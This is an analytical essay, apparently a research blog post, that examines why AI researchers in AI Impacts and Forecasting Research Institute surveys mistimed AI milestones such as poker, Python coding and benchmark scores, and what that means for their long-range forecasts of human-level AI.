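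The indirect evidence is better. Half of the respondents had worked in their area for five years or less, so some had not yet entered the field when Facebook announced Pluribus. AI Impacts estimated that the survey took around 15 minutes, and the tasks were one of its seven parts. If people divided their time evenly, they spent about two minutes writing twelve numbers, or thirty seconds per task, which is enough time to remember a famous result but not to look one up.

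The change between 2022 and 2023 also fits this explanation. The aggregate date for the Python task moved earlier, while the date for the poker task moved slightly later. By 2023 most researchers had presumably watched a chatbot write code, but little had happened to remind them of a poker program from 2019. Both tasks kept the same wording, so that alone can't explain why only the Python forecast improved.

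Some respondents made the opposite mistake and treated unmet milestones as already met. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analysed forecasts by 296 researchers, most of whom answered in autumn 2019, of when each task would be "achieved and made public". In the fixed-probabilities form, 19 people dated laundry folding and 19 dated Angry Birds. For each task, at least one of them gave zero years even for a 90% chance, although nobody had done either. One would expect errors in both directions from people guessing about areas they don't follow.

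### The question implied that nobody had done the task

A researcher who remembered Pluribus might still have hesitated to say the milestone had been met, because the phrase "how many years until" suggested that the organisers meant something harder. If this is why the dates were late, only finished tasks should have late dates, since the question is a normal one to ask about an unfinished task.

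Alexander's test with the five tasks credited to ChatGPT, which were unfinished at the time of the survey, counts against this explanation. Respondents put those five tasks four to ten years away and the three finished tasks only three to five years away. Their errors were therefore smaller on the finished tasks, where the question was misleading, although the tasks differ in difficulty.

The 2019 survey provides another test, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues left poker off their list because Pluribus had already met that milestone, and they asked about all Atari games in almost the same words as AI Impacts. DeepMind published Agent57 five to six months after most respondents had answered. Zhang and colleagues count Agent57 as meeting the Atari milestone, but Alexander and Levermore do not.

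Their respondents did not expect it so soon, and the aggregate forecast was 2024. None of the 21 people who got the fixed-probabilities question put the 50% date less than two years away. Another 15 people estimated the chance of success within one year, with a median of 10%. A quarter of them said 60% or more, so some may have known how close the programs were.

Both tests show that respondents tend to put a task several years away when they have no particular reason to think it is imminent. Neither shows what people do when they know a task is finished, because the tasks hadn't been finished at the time of these surveys. Someone who knew about Pluribus and distrusted the question would have given a late date for a reason the tests can't detect. Alexander's argument shows that the late dates can be explained without the wording, but not that the wording had no effect.

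That effect must have been limited. Suppose 60% of the people who dated poker knew about Pluribus. At least half of all respondents wrote five years or more. Even if everyone who hadn't heard of Pluribus wrote that, they would make up only 40% of respondents, so at least one in six of those who knew about it must have written five years or more too. A person who knows that a program has beaten professionals, and suspects that the question means something slightly harder, would more naturally write one or two years.

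The form of the question didn't stop people from writing zero, either. Alexander mentions zeros in the 2022 data, and the 2016 answers that Zhang and colleagues reanalysed include at least one of zero years for a 90% chance at poker, given half a year before Libratus won. At least one respondent in 2016 also thought that AI could already recognise a new object from a single picture.

The fixed-years question doesn't assume that a task is unfinished, so anyone who thinks it is finished can answer 100%. If "how many years until" had misled many people, answers to the fixed-years question should have implied earlier dates. They implied later ones, though Grace and colleagues don't report the comparison task by task.

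A 2018 survey described in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) asked respondents to estimate the percentage of human tasks that AI could feasibly do "at present", in five years and in ten years. This neutral form makes it natural to answer that AI can already do something. Asking half of the respondents about poker in this way, and the other half in the usual way, would show how much the wording matters.

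### They read the wording strictly

If respondents gave late dates because they read the tasks strictly, tasks with demanding conditions should have later dates than tasks with loose ones, but they don't. The description of the poker task is a single line, yet respondents in 2022 dated it two years later than the Python task, which has some of the most awkward conditions on the list. The task of answering questions with no definite answer requires only "good answers", yet it got the latest date of the five ChatGPT tasks.

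Strict reading could still matter for particular tasks. The anonymous respondent who objected to short summaries of the Python task is one example. Zhang and colleagues are a better one, because they had studied the list closely and followed the results. They kept the Python and picture tasks in 2019, in nearly the same words. In a paper posted in June 2022, the month the AI Impacts survey opened, they counted only poker and Atari as milestones achieved by the start of that year.

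They also wrote that several language tasks, such as the history essay, might already be feasible, but that to their knowledge nobody had tested recent models on them. Requiring a test is a sensible standard for "achieved and made public", though it is stricter than "feasible". A respondent who applied it in June 2022 would have counted poker as done, but not Python or picture grouping.

Zhang and colleagues may also have overlooked Codex, the most relevant system for the Python task. In their discussion of recent progress, they name three language models (BERT, GPT-3 and Gopher) but not Codex. They may have considered it and decided that it fell short. But if people who were tracking these milestones for a paper overlooked it, an ordinary respondent could easily have done so too.

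Respondents also seem to have reacted less to the wording than strict readers would. For the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues made the essay task harder by specifying a ten-page essay for a college class and requiring that somebody had achieved it publicly. When they averaged the answers in the same way as AI Impacts, the 50% date was 2026.0 in the 2016 survey and 2026.3 in the 2019 survey, so the expected wait shrank by about three years even though the task was harder. But language models improved between the surveys, and growing optimism could have hidden a real effect of the wording.

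### They gave a habitual number of years

Alexander suggests that forecasters often pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, then turn it into a date. He cites Platt's law, Charles Platt's observation that forecasts always seem to put transformative AI about 30 years away. Thirty years is close enough to interest an audience, but far enough away that nobody will ask which current research could produce it so quickly. Alexander applies the same reasoning to smaller tasks. If "six years" is how people express "hard but not impossible", they will say 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022.

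This can be measured. If a task's date is D₁ in one survey and D₂ in another survey T years later, the date has receded by the fraction

r = (D₂ − D₁) / T

of the time that has passed. Forecasters who have a fixed date in mind and learn nothing new produce r = 0, while forecasters who always give the same distance produce r = 1.

In the six years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median task's forecast date moved three years later, so r was about one half. The mean shift was only about one year later because three dates moved much earlier: proving publishable theorems by 29 years, the Putnam mathematics contest by 24 and writing a bestseller by 14. Without those three tasks, the mean shift was 3.3 years later.

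The size of the shift varied by task. For ten of the 32 tasks, including laundry, sorting long lists and answering easily googled questions, the forecast date moved between five and six years later, so the expected wait hardly changed. For eight others, the date moved exactly one year later because the median wait fell from ten years to five.

Round numbers like these dominate Alexander's tables:

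| Median wait | Tasks in 2016 | Tasks in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 years | 3 | 16 |
| Exactly 10 years | 15 | 6 |
| Any other number | 14 | 10 |

The 16 tasks forecast in 2022 to be five years away include poker, folding laundry, assembling any Lego set, matching the best students at the Putnam and working out the physical laws of a virtual world. These problems are so different that AI is very unlikely to become able to do them all in the same year. Rounding explains part of the pattern. People prefer to write 5 or 10, so the median tends to land on one of them, and a five may stand for anything from about three to seven years. Even so, we can learn little about any one task from a date that half the list shares.

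Habit doesn't fully explain the poker forecasts. The median wait was three years in 2016, so respondents with the same habit in 2022 would have said 2025. Instead they said 2027, eight years later than the 2016 forecast. No other task on the list had its date pushed back as far. Timing may have contributed. The 2016 survey opened less than two months after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, when many researchers were probably wondering which game would be next. By 2022, language and image models dominated AI news.

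Forecasts for the Python milestone followed Platt's law at first, then departed from it. The median forecast was ten years away both in 2016 and in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, but only three years away in 2022, a year after Codex. The 2016 and 2019 groups were small, with 17 and 11 people, and the 2019 question required a public achievement. Still, the drop suggests that researchers updated their forecasts when a result was close to their own work.

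Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. Four of them forecast the Python milestone in the fixed-probabilities form both times, and their median was ten years in each survey. Across all tasks, the people who got this form gave longer timelines in 2019 than in 2016 (p = 0.04). The stricter 2019 criterion may explain some of the increase, but the answers show no sign that people were counting down to a fixed date.

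### The form of the question and the averaging

Alexander's dates are median answers to the fixed-probabilities question, so neither the fixed-years question nor the averaging of curves can explain why his table shows poker in 2027. Both do affect the aggregate forecasts, which include all the 2023 dates in the chart by Grace and colleagues.

The 2016 answers on poker show how far apart the two forms can be. The 20 people who got the fixed-probabilities question gave poker a median of three years for an even chance. The 17 who got the fixed-years question gave it a median chance of only 70% within ten years. To turn their answer into a 50% date, suppose that each person's forecast follows an exponential curve,

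F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m),

where *m* is the number of years until the chance reaches 50%. A 70% chance within ten years gives *m* = 10 / log₂(1/0.3), or 5.8 years. That is almost twice the three years from the other group.

The same formula shows what happens to a confident respondent. An answer of "90% within 10 years" gives

m = 10 / log₂(10) = 3.0 years.

A person who believes a task is already finished may still leave a 10% chance that they have misunderstood it. The curve fitted to their answers then puts their 50% date three years in the future. If they answer 99%, that date is still 1.5 years away. If they answer 100% for all three periods, any curve that nearly reaches 100% by the tenth year fits, whether it crosses 50% next month or five years from now. The date the analyst gets then depends on where the fitting program starts its search.

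The late dates seem to come partly from the periods researchers were asked about. In 2016, when the shortest period was ten years, the fixed-years group gave grouping pictures only a 50% chance within that time, while the fixed-probabilities group expected an even chance after 4.5 years. Zhang and colleagues asked about 1, 5 and 10 years instead of 10, 20 and 50, and the fixed-years forecasts were no longer consistently later. For grouping pictures, the median fixed-years respondent gave an 80% chance within five years, while the fixed-probabilities group put an even chance five years away. For transcribing speech, the fixed-years forecast was still later, with a 40% chance within five years against an even chance at five. One explanation is that people who are unsure choose a middling probability for whatever periods they see.

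Averaging has a different effect. Suppose that a share *s* of respondents say a task is done, and each of the others has an exponential curve that reaches 50% after 8 years. The aggregate is

G(t) = s + (1 − s)(1 − 2^(−t/8)),

which reaches one half after 8 · log₂(2(1 − s)) years, if *s* is below one half.

| Share who say "done" | Median answer | 50% date of the aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 years | 8.0 years |
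| 20% | 8 years | 5.4 years |
| 40% | 8 years | 2.1 years |
| 49% | 8 years | 0.2 years |

With 40% of respondents certain that the task is finished, the aggregate forecast is still 2.1 years in the future. That is closer to the truth than the median answer, which ignores the informed minority completely. A large minority may therefore have known that a milestone had been met even where the 2023 chart dates it a few years ahead.

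The calculation assumes that analysts treat "done" as certainty from the first day. Grace and colleagues recorded the opposite answer, "never", as 100,000,000 years in 2023 and, in 2022, as the largest number anyone else had given, but they state no rule for zeros in the timing questions. Their exclusion rules wouldn't remove a row of three zeros, and Zhang and colleagues list zeros among the valid answers from 2016. The fitted curve presumably bunches up as close to the survey date as the program allows, which would do little harm.

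An answer of "2019" for poker would be harder to handle. The cleaning rule treats any number between 2000 and 3000 as a calendar year and subtracts the year of the survey. In 2022 that would have given −3, which a gamma curve can't represent because it covers only positive times. Grace and colleagues don't mention whether anyone gave such an answer.

The choice of averaging method can matter more than any of this. Grace and colleagues averaged respondents' gamma curves. Each curve has two parameters, a shape (how concentrated the forecast is) and a scale (how far it stretches over time), and their product is the average wait. Zhang and colleagues instead drew one curve from the median shape and the median scale, citing evidence that this method is more accurate and less sensitive to outliers. When they applied both methods to the same 29 answers from 2016 about grouping pictures, averaging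 the curves gave a 50% date of late 2023, while using the median parameters gave late 2034.

Three invented respondents show how this can happen:

| Respondent | Shape | Scale | Years to a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 20 | 4.5 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 18.4 |

The median shape is 4 and the median scale is 5, so the group's curve is the same as C's. It reaches 50% after 18 years, although the other two expect success in under five years. The average of the three curves reaches 50% after six years.

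### Why Python has two dates

Alexander gives 2025 as the 2022 survey's forecast for the Python milestone, while other summaries, including *The case for AGI by 2030*, give about 2027. Both are probably correct. Alexander's date is based on the median answer, which was three years, and the later date almost certainly comes from the aggregate forecast. Grace and colleagues plot that date but don't print it, which would explain why the other summaries give only an approximate year.

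A gap of this size is easy to produce. If half of the respondents' exponential curves reach 50% after three years and the other half reach it after eight, the average curve reaches 50% after 4.7 years, in early 2027. The formula gives eight years for someone who answers "58% within 10 years". These inputs are only an illustration, and the aggregate date can also be the earlier of the two, as it was for Python in 2016.

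On a like-for-like comparison, the forecast for Python moved from about 2027 to 2025, the aggregate date in the 2023 survey. Comparing that date with Alexander's 2025, which isn't a like-for-like figure, would wrongly suggest that ChatGPT made no difference to the forecast.

### Which explanations hold up

Ignorance and habit together best explain the poker forecasts. People who didn't know that a program had beaten the professionals still had to write something, and may have chosen a customary number. That would explain why so few wrote zero and why the median was five. Strict reading is a weak alternative here because the task is so short, and because Zhang and colleagues, who read the milestones carefully, had already dropped it as achieved.

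If this is right, the poker date shows that many researchers had missed a prominent result outside their own area. Most had probably never thought about the state of poker programs before the question appeared, so the date doesn't show that they had misjudged it. It also doesn't show that nearly all of them were unaware of the result, because the median could be five years even if almost half of the respondents knew about Pluribus and wrote zero.

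Strict reading is a more plausible explanation for the late dates given to the Python and picture-grouping milestones, because a well-informed person could doubt that any published system met the full description. Such a person's late date is a judgment about the wording and may reflect more knowledge than an answer of zero years. The published medians combine these answers with those of people who had never heard of Codex or novel class discovery, and they don't show how many people were in each group.

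Because the question asked "how many years until" a milestone would be met, some respondents who knew it had already been met may have lacked the confidence to contradict the questionnaire and given a late date. The evidence suggests that this was uncommon. The effects of the question's form and of averaging the answers don't show what respondents knew. They can shift an aggregate date by several years, which makes an error of two or three years in the 2023 chart hard to interpret, but they can't explain the 2022 median for poker.

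## Does the error appear when the milestone is a test score?

A researcher who doubts that Codex met the Python milestone can point to its wording, but a test score is much harder to dispute that way. If a developer has already published a score of 33% on a named test, anyone who still forecasts a record of 14% a year from now probably hasn't seen the result.

The most useful forecasts of this kind come from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). In its surveys on virology, programming and task length, AI reached or came close to the median forecast far sooner than respondents expected. But nobody had published any of those scores before the relevant survey opened, so these respondents made a different mistake from the one about poker.

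### Matching a team of virologists

FRI's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. FRI asked participants how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028, how that risk would change if language models gained various abilities, and when they expected models to have those abilities.

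One of these abilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The median respondent expected this to happen after 2030. FRI worked with SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025. SecureBio's paper on the test gives o3 a score of 43.8%, while individual virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. FRI, however, compared o3 with a team.

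The experts answered the survey before the team tested the virologists and the models. According to the study's abstract, which the Centre for the Governance of AI published under the title *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert thought that matching the virologists would raise the annual risk of such an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, and this answer prompted the test. FRI writes in its memo that models gained some of the abilities "in the months after" the experts "were surveyed". The memo's heading, "Experts are underestimating current LLM capabilities", sounds like the poker mistake, and the abstract describes models that had "already crossed" the threshold, but "already" means by the time of publication.

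The respondents could not have looked up the answer, because nobody had yet measured how well the best team would do. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it, so the ability may have existed in private while some of them were answering. By the AI Impacts definition of "feasible", the right answer was probably zero years. FRI instead asked when AI would actually do it, which turned out to be within months, while the median respondent expected it to take at least five years.

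### Hard programming problems

FRI also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a monthly survey of 339 experts. The fourth round ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, according to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One question was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test made of programming contest problems. Its designers keep adding new problems so that models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. When the test came out earlier in 2025, the best model solved about half of the medium problems and none of the hard ones.

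The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 soon scored 33%. FRI says this result came after the survey closed, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) is dated 11 December, nine days before the survey closed. Late respondents could have tried the model, though they couldn't have looked up its score on this test.

The model had reached the median forecast for 2030 about five years early, but on a small number of problems. According to a reader's comment under FRI's post, the hard set had 15 problems, so each counted for 6.7 percentage points. The four best models at the time of the question had solved one each. A score of 14% therefore meant about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 15% to 58%, so the forecast was too low, but by an uncertain amount.

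The commenter also argues that the improvement was smaller than it looks, because the earlier models had together solved three different problems and GPT-5.2 added only two. This is a fair point about what AI could do as a whole, but the question was about the best score.

Benjamin Todd, a writer who sits on the panel, gives a higher figure of 53% for the best score by the end of 2025 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). That would be eight of the 15 problems if he means the same set. FRI's 33% is the safer number because FRI names the model and the set of problems. Both figures are well above 14%.

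### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, measures a model's "time horizon", which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human working time, that the model should complete with a given reliability. A model with an 80% horizon of three hours should succeed four times out of five on tasks that take a skilled person three hours. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

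From 20 April to 11 May 2026, FRI asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. According to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

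| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Mythos Preview, 8 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 3 hours | 6 minutes above |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 18 minutes below |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 24 minutes below |

Only the public's median date had passed by then, though the other two were still more than seven months away. Anyone who answered in the last three days with a figure below 3.1 hours was forecasting a record lower than the one METR had just published. They would have made the same mistake as the poker forecasters, though they had much less time to hear the news.

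Todd writes that AI passed three hours in April, perhaps because he counts from the model's announcement. LessWrong users were discussing the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's technical document about the model, by about 7 April, almost two weeks before the survey opened. One commenter converted scores on a coding test into time horizons and estimated an 80% horizon of 11 hours for the model. The commenter distrusted the method, and METR's figure was less than a third of that estimate. A well-informed respondent could have expected the record to rise but had no reliable way of knowing how far.

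Not knowing the record is a poor explanation for a low forecast by anyone who started from the 1.5-hour baseline. The experts' forecast seems low because it implies slow growth, from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and the end of December, which means doubling about every seven months. METR had found that rate in its original study of models since 2019, but progress had since sped up, and another commenter in the LessWrong discussion gave METR's latest estimate as 4.3 months. At that rate the record would reach about 5.8 hours by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast of six. Todd says his earlier forecasts were too low partly because they often fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one.

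### Before, during or after the survey

The dates sort the scores as follows:

| Test | Median forecast | Result | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Match the best team after 2030 | o3 matched it by April 2025 | Passed in the months after the survey |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026 | 33% | Passed soon after; model released during the survey |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes | Passed the public's median during the survey |

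None of the test-score milestones had been reached before the survey opened. In that respect they resemble the five tasks that graders credit to ChatGPT. Forecasters who got these milestones wrong misjudged the speed of progress, a mistake that even someone who reads every new result can make.

These cases therefore can't show whether researchers overlook published scores. They do show that forecast dates can be too late even without a strict reading of the milestone. The LiveCodeBench Pro question asked for a percentage, and the median forecast was still far too low.

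### Were forecasters always too slow?

FRI found similar errors over longer periods. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares later results with the forecasts that 169 domain experts and superforecasters made in FRI's 2022 tournament. The tests were MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

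| Test | Superforecasters' probability for the actual result | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The domain experts did better on every test, but they came close to giving the result an even chance only on QuALITY. Participants in the same tournament weren't simply pessimistic about technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it actually cost $7.50.

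Other groups have forecast AI test scores well. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the research organisation Epoch AI judged that the median forecasts in one survey were basically right for two tests, FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) and RE-Bench (AI research tasks), and fairly close for two more. The exception was Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where the median was 20 points too low. Based on the reasons a few dozen respondents gave, Epoch AI suspects that respondents paid too little attention to the existing trend and too much to how hard the exercises seemed.

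FRI's tournament supports that diagnosis to some extent. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, although FRI notes that the rule did well partly because many of the quantities changed slowly. The coding forecast also looks like a guess based on difficulty. When a record is one problem in 15, two seems a cautious guess for the following year. Todd admits to a related error. He now thinks a logarithmic scale is the right one for steady progress, and on that scale going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

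### What a score leaves open

When a milestone is a numerical threshold, the argument is less about how the task is worded and more about how the test is built. FRI's virology result depends on which experts made up the five teams. The wording also varies slightly. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* charts when respondents thought AI would "outperform" the best team, while FRI reports that o3 could "match" it. The problems in LiveCodeBench Pro change over time, and FRI says that later scores may be lower than 33% but that it will still settle the question at 33% or more.

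METR's horizons depend on human working times. It pays skilled contractors to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The contractors know little about a project beforehand, so METR thinks its estimates are probably longer than the time an expert would need in a normal job. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates. It is therefore uncertain what a horizon of "three hours" means.

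METR then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, a logistic curve on the logarithm of task time gives

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

and the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/b). Take a model with a 50% horizon of four hours. Its 80% horizon is 42 minutes if *b* is 0.8 and 76 minutes if *b* is 1.2, so a modest change in the slope nearly doubles the figure.

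METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that many reasonable changes to the statistical model lower recent 50% horizons and often raise 80% horizons. Most results stay inside the very wide confidence intervals, and the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of model. Such changes could easily erase Mythos Preview's six-minute margin over the public's forecast or its shortfall against the experts' forecast. They are less likely to account for the doubling since the survey opened.

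An experiment in biology directly tested whether a score shows real ability. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models from summer 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that FRI asked 77 people to forecast the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with language models would complete all three tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with a median of 40%.

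Respondents in one study expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a test, while those in the other expected models to help beginners in the laboratory much more than they did. These results are compatible because a model can correctly explain why an experiment failed and still not help a novice who lacks practice with the physical work. Someone who gave a late date for the virology test may have been thinking of laboratory skill. If so, the forecast was wrong about the score but less wrong about what AI could do for a beginner.

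## Does misjudging the present discredit the longer forecasts?

Grace and colleagues report that researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. A critic can argue that people who placed the poker milestone eight years too late, after the result had been in the news, can't be trusted to forecast something vaguer and decades away.

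### The evidence for distrust

Alexander found that the 2022 respondents were also bad at predicting the order in which AI would do the tasks. The correlation between the predicted and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. He counted nine tasks as met by June 2023 and 23 as unmet, and the median forecast date for both groups was 2027. On average, respondents expected the nine only about a year earlier than the 23.

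Rounding explains some of this, because half of the tasks share the date 2027, and nobody knew in 2023 in which order AI would do the unfinished ones. The correlation and the forecasts are both rough, but the correlation gives no sign that respondents knew which problems were close to being solved.

Alexander's other figure, that AI did eight of the nine tasks before their 10% dates, makes the forecasts look worse than they were. The earliest median date on the 2022 list was 2024, so any task that AI had done by June 2023 was bound to be early. The fair comparison is with all 32 tasks, of which AI would do about three before their 10% dates if those dates were well calibrated. It had already done eight, and that number could only rise. However, the judges credited five of the nine tasks to ChatGPT, so the early results were closer to one large surprise than to eight separate ones.

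The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours makes a similar point using the Python task, though poker would have been a better example because its wording is only one line long. The charity's review, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, describes the researchers' estimates as historically "too pessimistic". It suggests this is because people can publish AI papers by specialising in one type of algorithm, which doesn't make them good at judging trends across the whole field. 80,000 Hours therefore distrusts the survey's specific numbers, and concludes only that a significant fraction of researchers saw something like human-level AI as a realistic near-term possibility.

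### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

The 2016 respondents did better. Levermore measured how much better with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability that a forecaster gave to each event and what happened:

B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²] / N

Here *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The median respondent in 2016 gave poker a 90% chance within 5.5 years. AI reached that milestone, so poker contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. Python had passed only its 10% date by then, but AI had reached that milestone too, so it contributes (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81.

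Levermore scored all 32 tasks this way. He rounded each probability down to the last of the three marks (10%, 50% or 90%) that the median respondent had passed, and counted anything below 10% as 10%. Using the 2016 dates and his first set of verdicts, one can rebuild the calculation:

| Probability within 5.5 years | Tasks | Met | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 7 | 4 | 1.75 |
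| 10% | 24 | 5 | 4.24 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.00 |

He published a score of 0.19, which is 6.00 divided by 32. When he replaced StarCraft with the task of explaining a program's moves, which is in the 10% row, the sum rose to 6.80 and the score to 0.21.

He then tested whether other forecasts would have done better. Multiplying or dividing every predicted wait by 1.5 gave scores of 0.26 and 0.27, though his summary and his detailed list differ on which score belongs to which change. Assigning the forecasts to the tasks at random gave 0.31. He concluded that people should trust the researchers' unresolved forecasts slightly more, and be a little warier of dates more than 1.5 times nearer or further away than those forecasts.

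That reading is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than the scores suggest. AI had done fewer than a third of the tasks, so answering 50% to everything is easy to beat. The respondents expected roughly nine of the 32 tasks to be done. Someone who shared that expectation but knew nothing about the individual tasks would have given each a 28% chance and scored 0.22, almost the same as the respondents.

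His random assignment was also a single, unlucky draw, since the average over all possible assignments is 0.27. He finally judged that AI had done four of the eight tasks that respondents thought at least 50% likely, and six of the other 24. A random ordering would do at least that well about one time in five.

The test of shorter waits also misses some forecasts that were too long. The six tasks in the 10% row that AI did all had a median wait of exactly ten years. Dividing ten by 1.5 gives 6.7 years, which is still beyond the 5.5-year cut-off, so Levermore's rounding leaves those forecasts at 10%. The respondents should have put these tasks much closer, but shortening the waits in his test doesn't improve their scores on them.

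The 2016 respondents therefore had a good idea of how many tasks AI would do but only a faint idea of which ones. Knowing how many is more useful for forecasting HLMI, which depends on the overall pace of progress. But the 2022 respondents got the pace wrong, and Alexander suspects that the 2016 respondents were just lucky in the number of years they habitually gave.

### From present knowledge to distant dates

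Even a clear failure on poker counts against the HLMI dates only if the same weakness affects both. If a researcher's knowledge is three years out of date, but he is right about how fast AI improves and how far it has to go, his HLMI date will be three years late, which is a small error on a forecast of decades. If he knows all the latest results but thinks AI is improving at half its real speed, he will say HLMI is 40 years away when it is 20. Not having heard of Pluribus is a case of out-of-date knowledge, but failing to expect anything like ChatGPT looks more like underestimating the speed of progress.

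There is little direct evidence on whether better-informed researchers forecast different dates for HLMI. Grace and colleagues compared the dates by respondents' citation counts and by their time in the field, and neither made a significant difference. But each group had only 36 to 65 people, and a well-cited researcher may know no more about poker programs than other researchers do. A better test would compare the HLMI dates of people who dated the poker milestone correctly with those of people who didn't. The 2023 survey data are public, and if AI Impacts assigned the questions independently, roughly 150 people answered both the poker and HLMI questions.

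Another of the survey's questions suggests that unfamiliarity with other areas doesn't explain why respondents' HLMI dates are distant. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area had covered since they began working in it. An area that covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another 20 at that rate. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 when respondents forecast HLMI directly. People presumably know the latest results in their own area, yet their estimates still imply that it is about two decades from human-level ability. Each projection covers only one area, though, and HLMI requires human-level ability in all of them.

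New information about current systems clearly affected the long forecasts. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved only one year earlier. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included the release of ChatGPT. In the same period, the date for machines being able to do every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Some of that was a response to progress that nobody could have known about in 2022. But a forecast that moves so far so quickly must depend heavily on what respondents have recently seen.

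Levermore looked for evidence on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades, and found none either way. 80,000 Hours raises the same doubt about professional forecasters. If short-term skill doesn't carry over to long-term forecasts, the respectable score from 2016 doesn't support the HLMI dates, and the poker error counts against them less than it seems to.

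The HLMI answers contradict each other, which is a better reason to distrust the long forecasts. In 2023, respondents who got the fixed-probabilities question gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who got the fixed-years question said 34 years. Grace and colleagues also report an even chance that AI can do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is made up of tasks. Both gaps are in the long forecasts themselves and are much larger than the poker error.

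Grace and colleagues accept most of this. They write that there are signs that their respondents "are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we asked". They nevertheless think that researchers' familiarity with the technology makes them among the people best placed to make educated guesses, and that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate. That depends on the kind of noise. If *N* people share a bias *b* and also make independent errors of typical size *σ*, the expected squared error of their average is

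b² + σ²/N.

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question on HLMI. If their errors were independent and typically 20 years, the average of their answers would be off by only about half a year, but a shared bias of ten years would remain ten years however many people answered.

We can't use the poker forecasts to estimate how large the shared bias is for HLMI. Nobody can answer less than zero years for a milestone that has already been reached, so every error makes the date too late, and averaging can't cancel the errors. Forecasts of HLMI can be too early or too late, so some of their errors should cancel.

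### Laundry and the direction of the error

Researchers' forecasts have been wrong in both directions, so simply moving their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier wouldn't correct it. Levermore judged that by early 2023 AI had progressed faster than the 2016 respondents expected in writing text and code, but slower in games and robotics. Angry Birds was still unbeaten that June. Alexander counted six milestones in the 2016 survey that AI reached earlier than the respondents expected, and six that it reached later or still hadn't reached.

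Folding laundry is the easiest of the late tasks to check today. The questionnaire's standard is a machine that folds "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". The median respondent in 2016 expected this by the end of 2021, and the median respondent in 2022 expected it in 2027.

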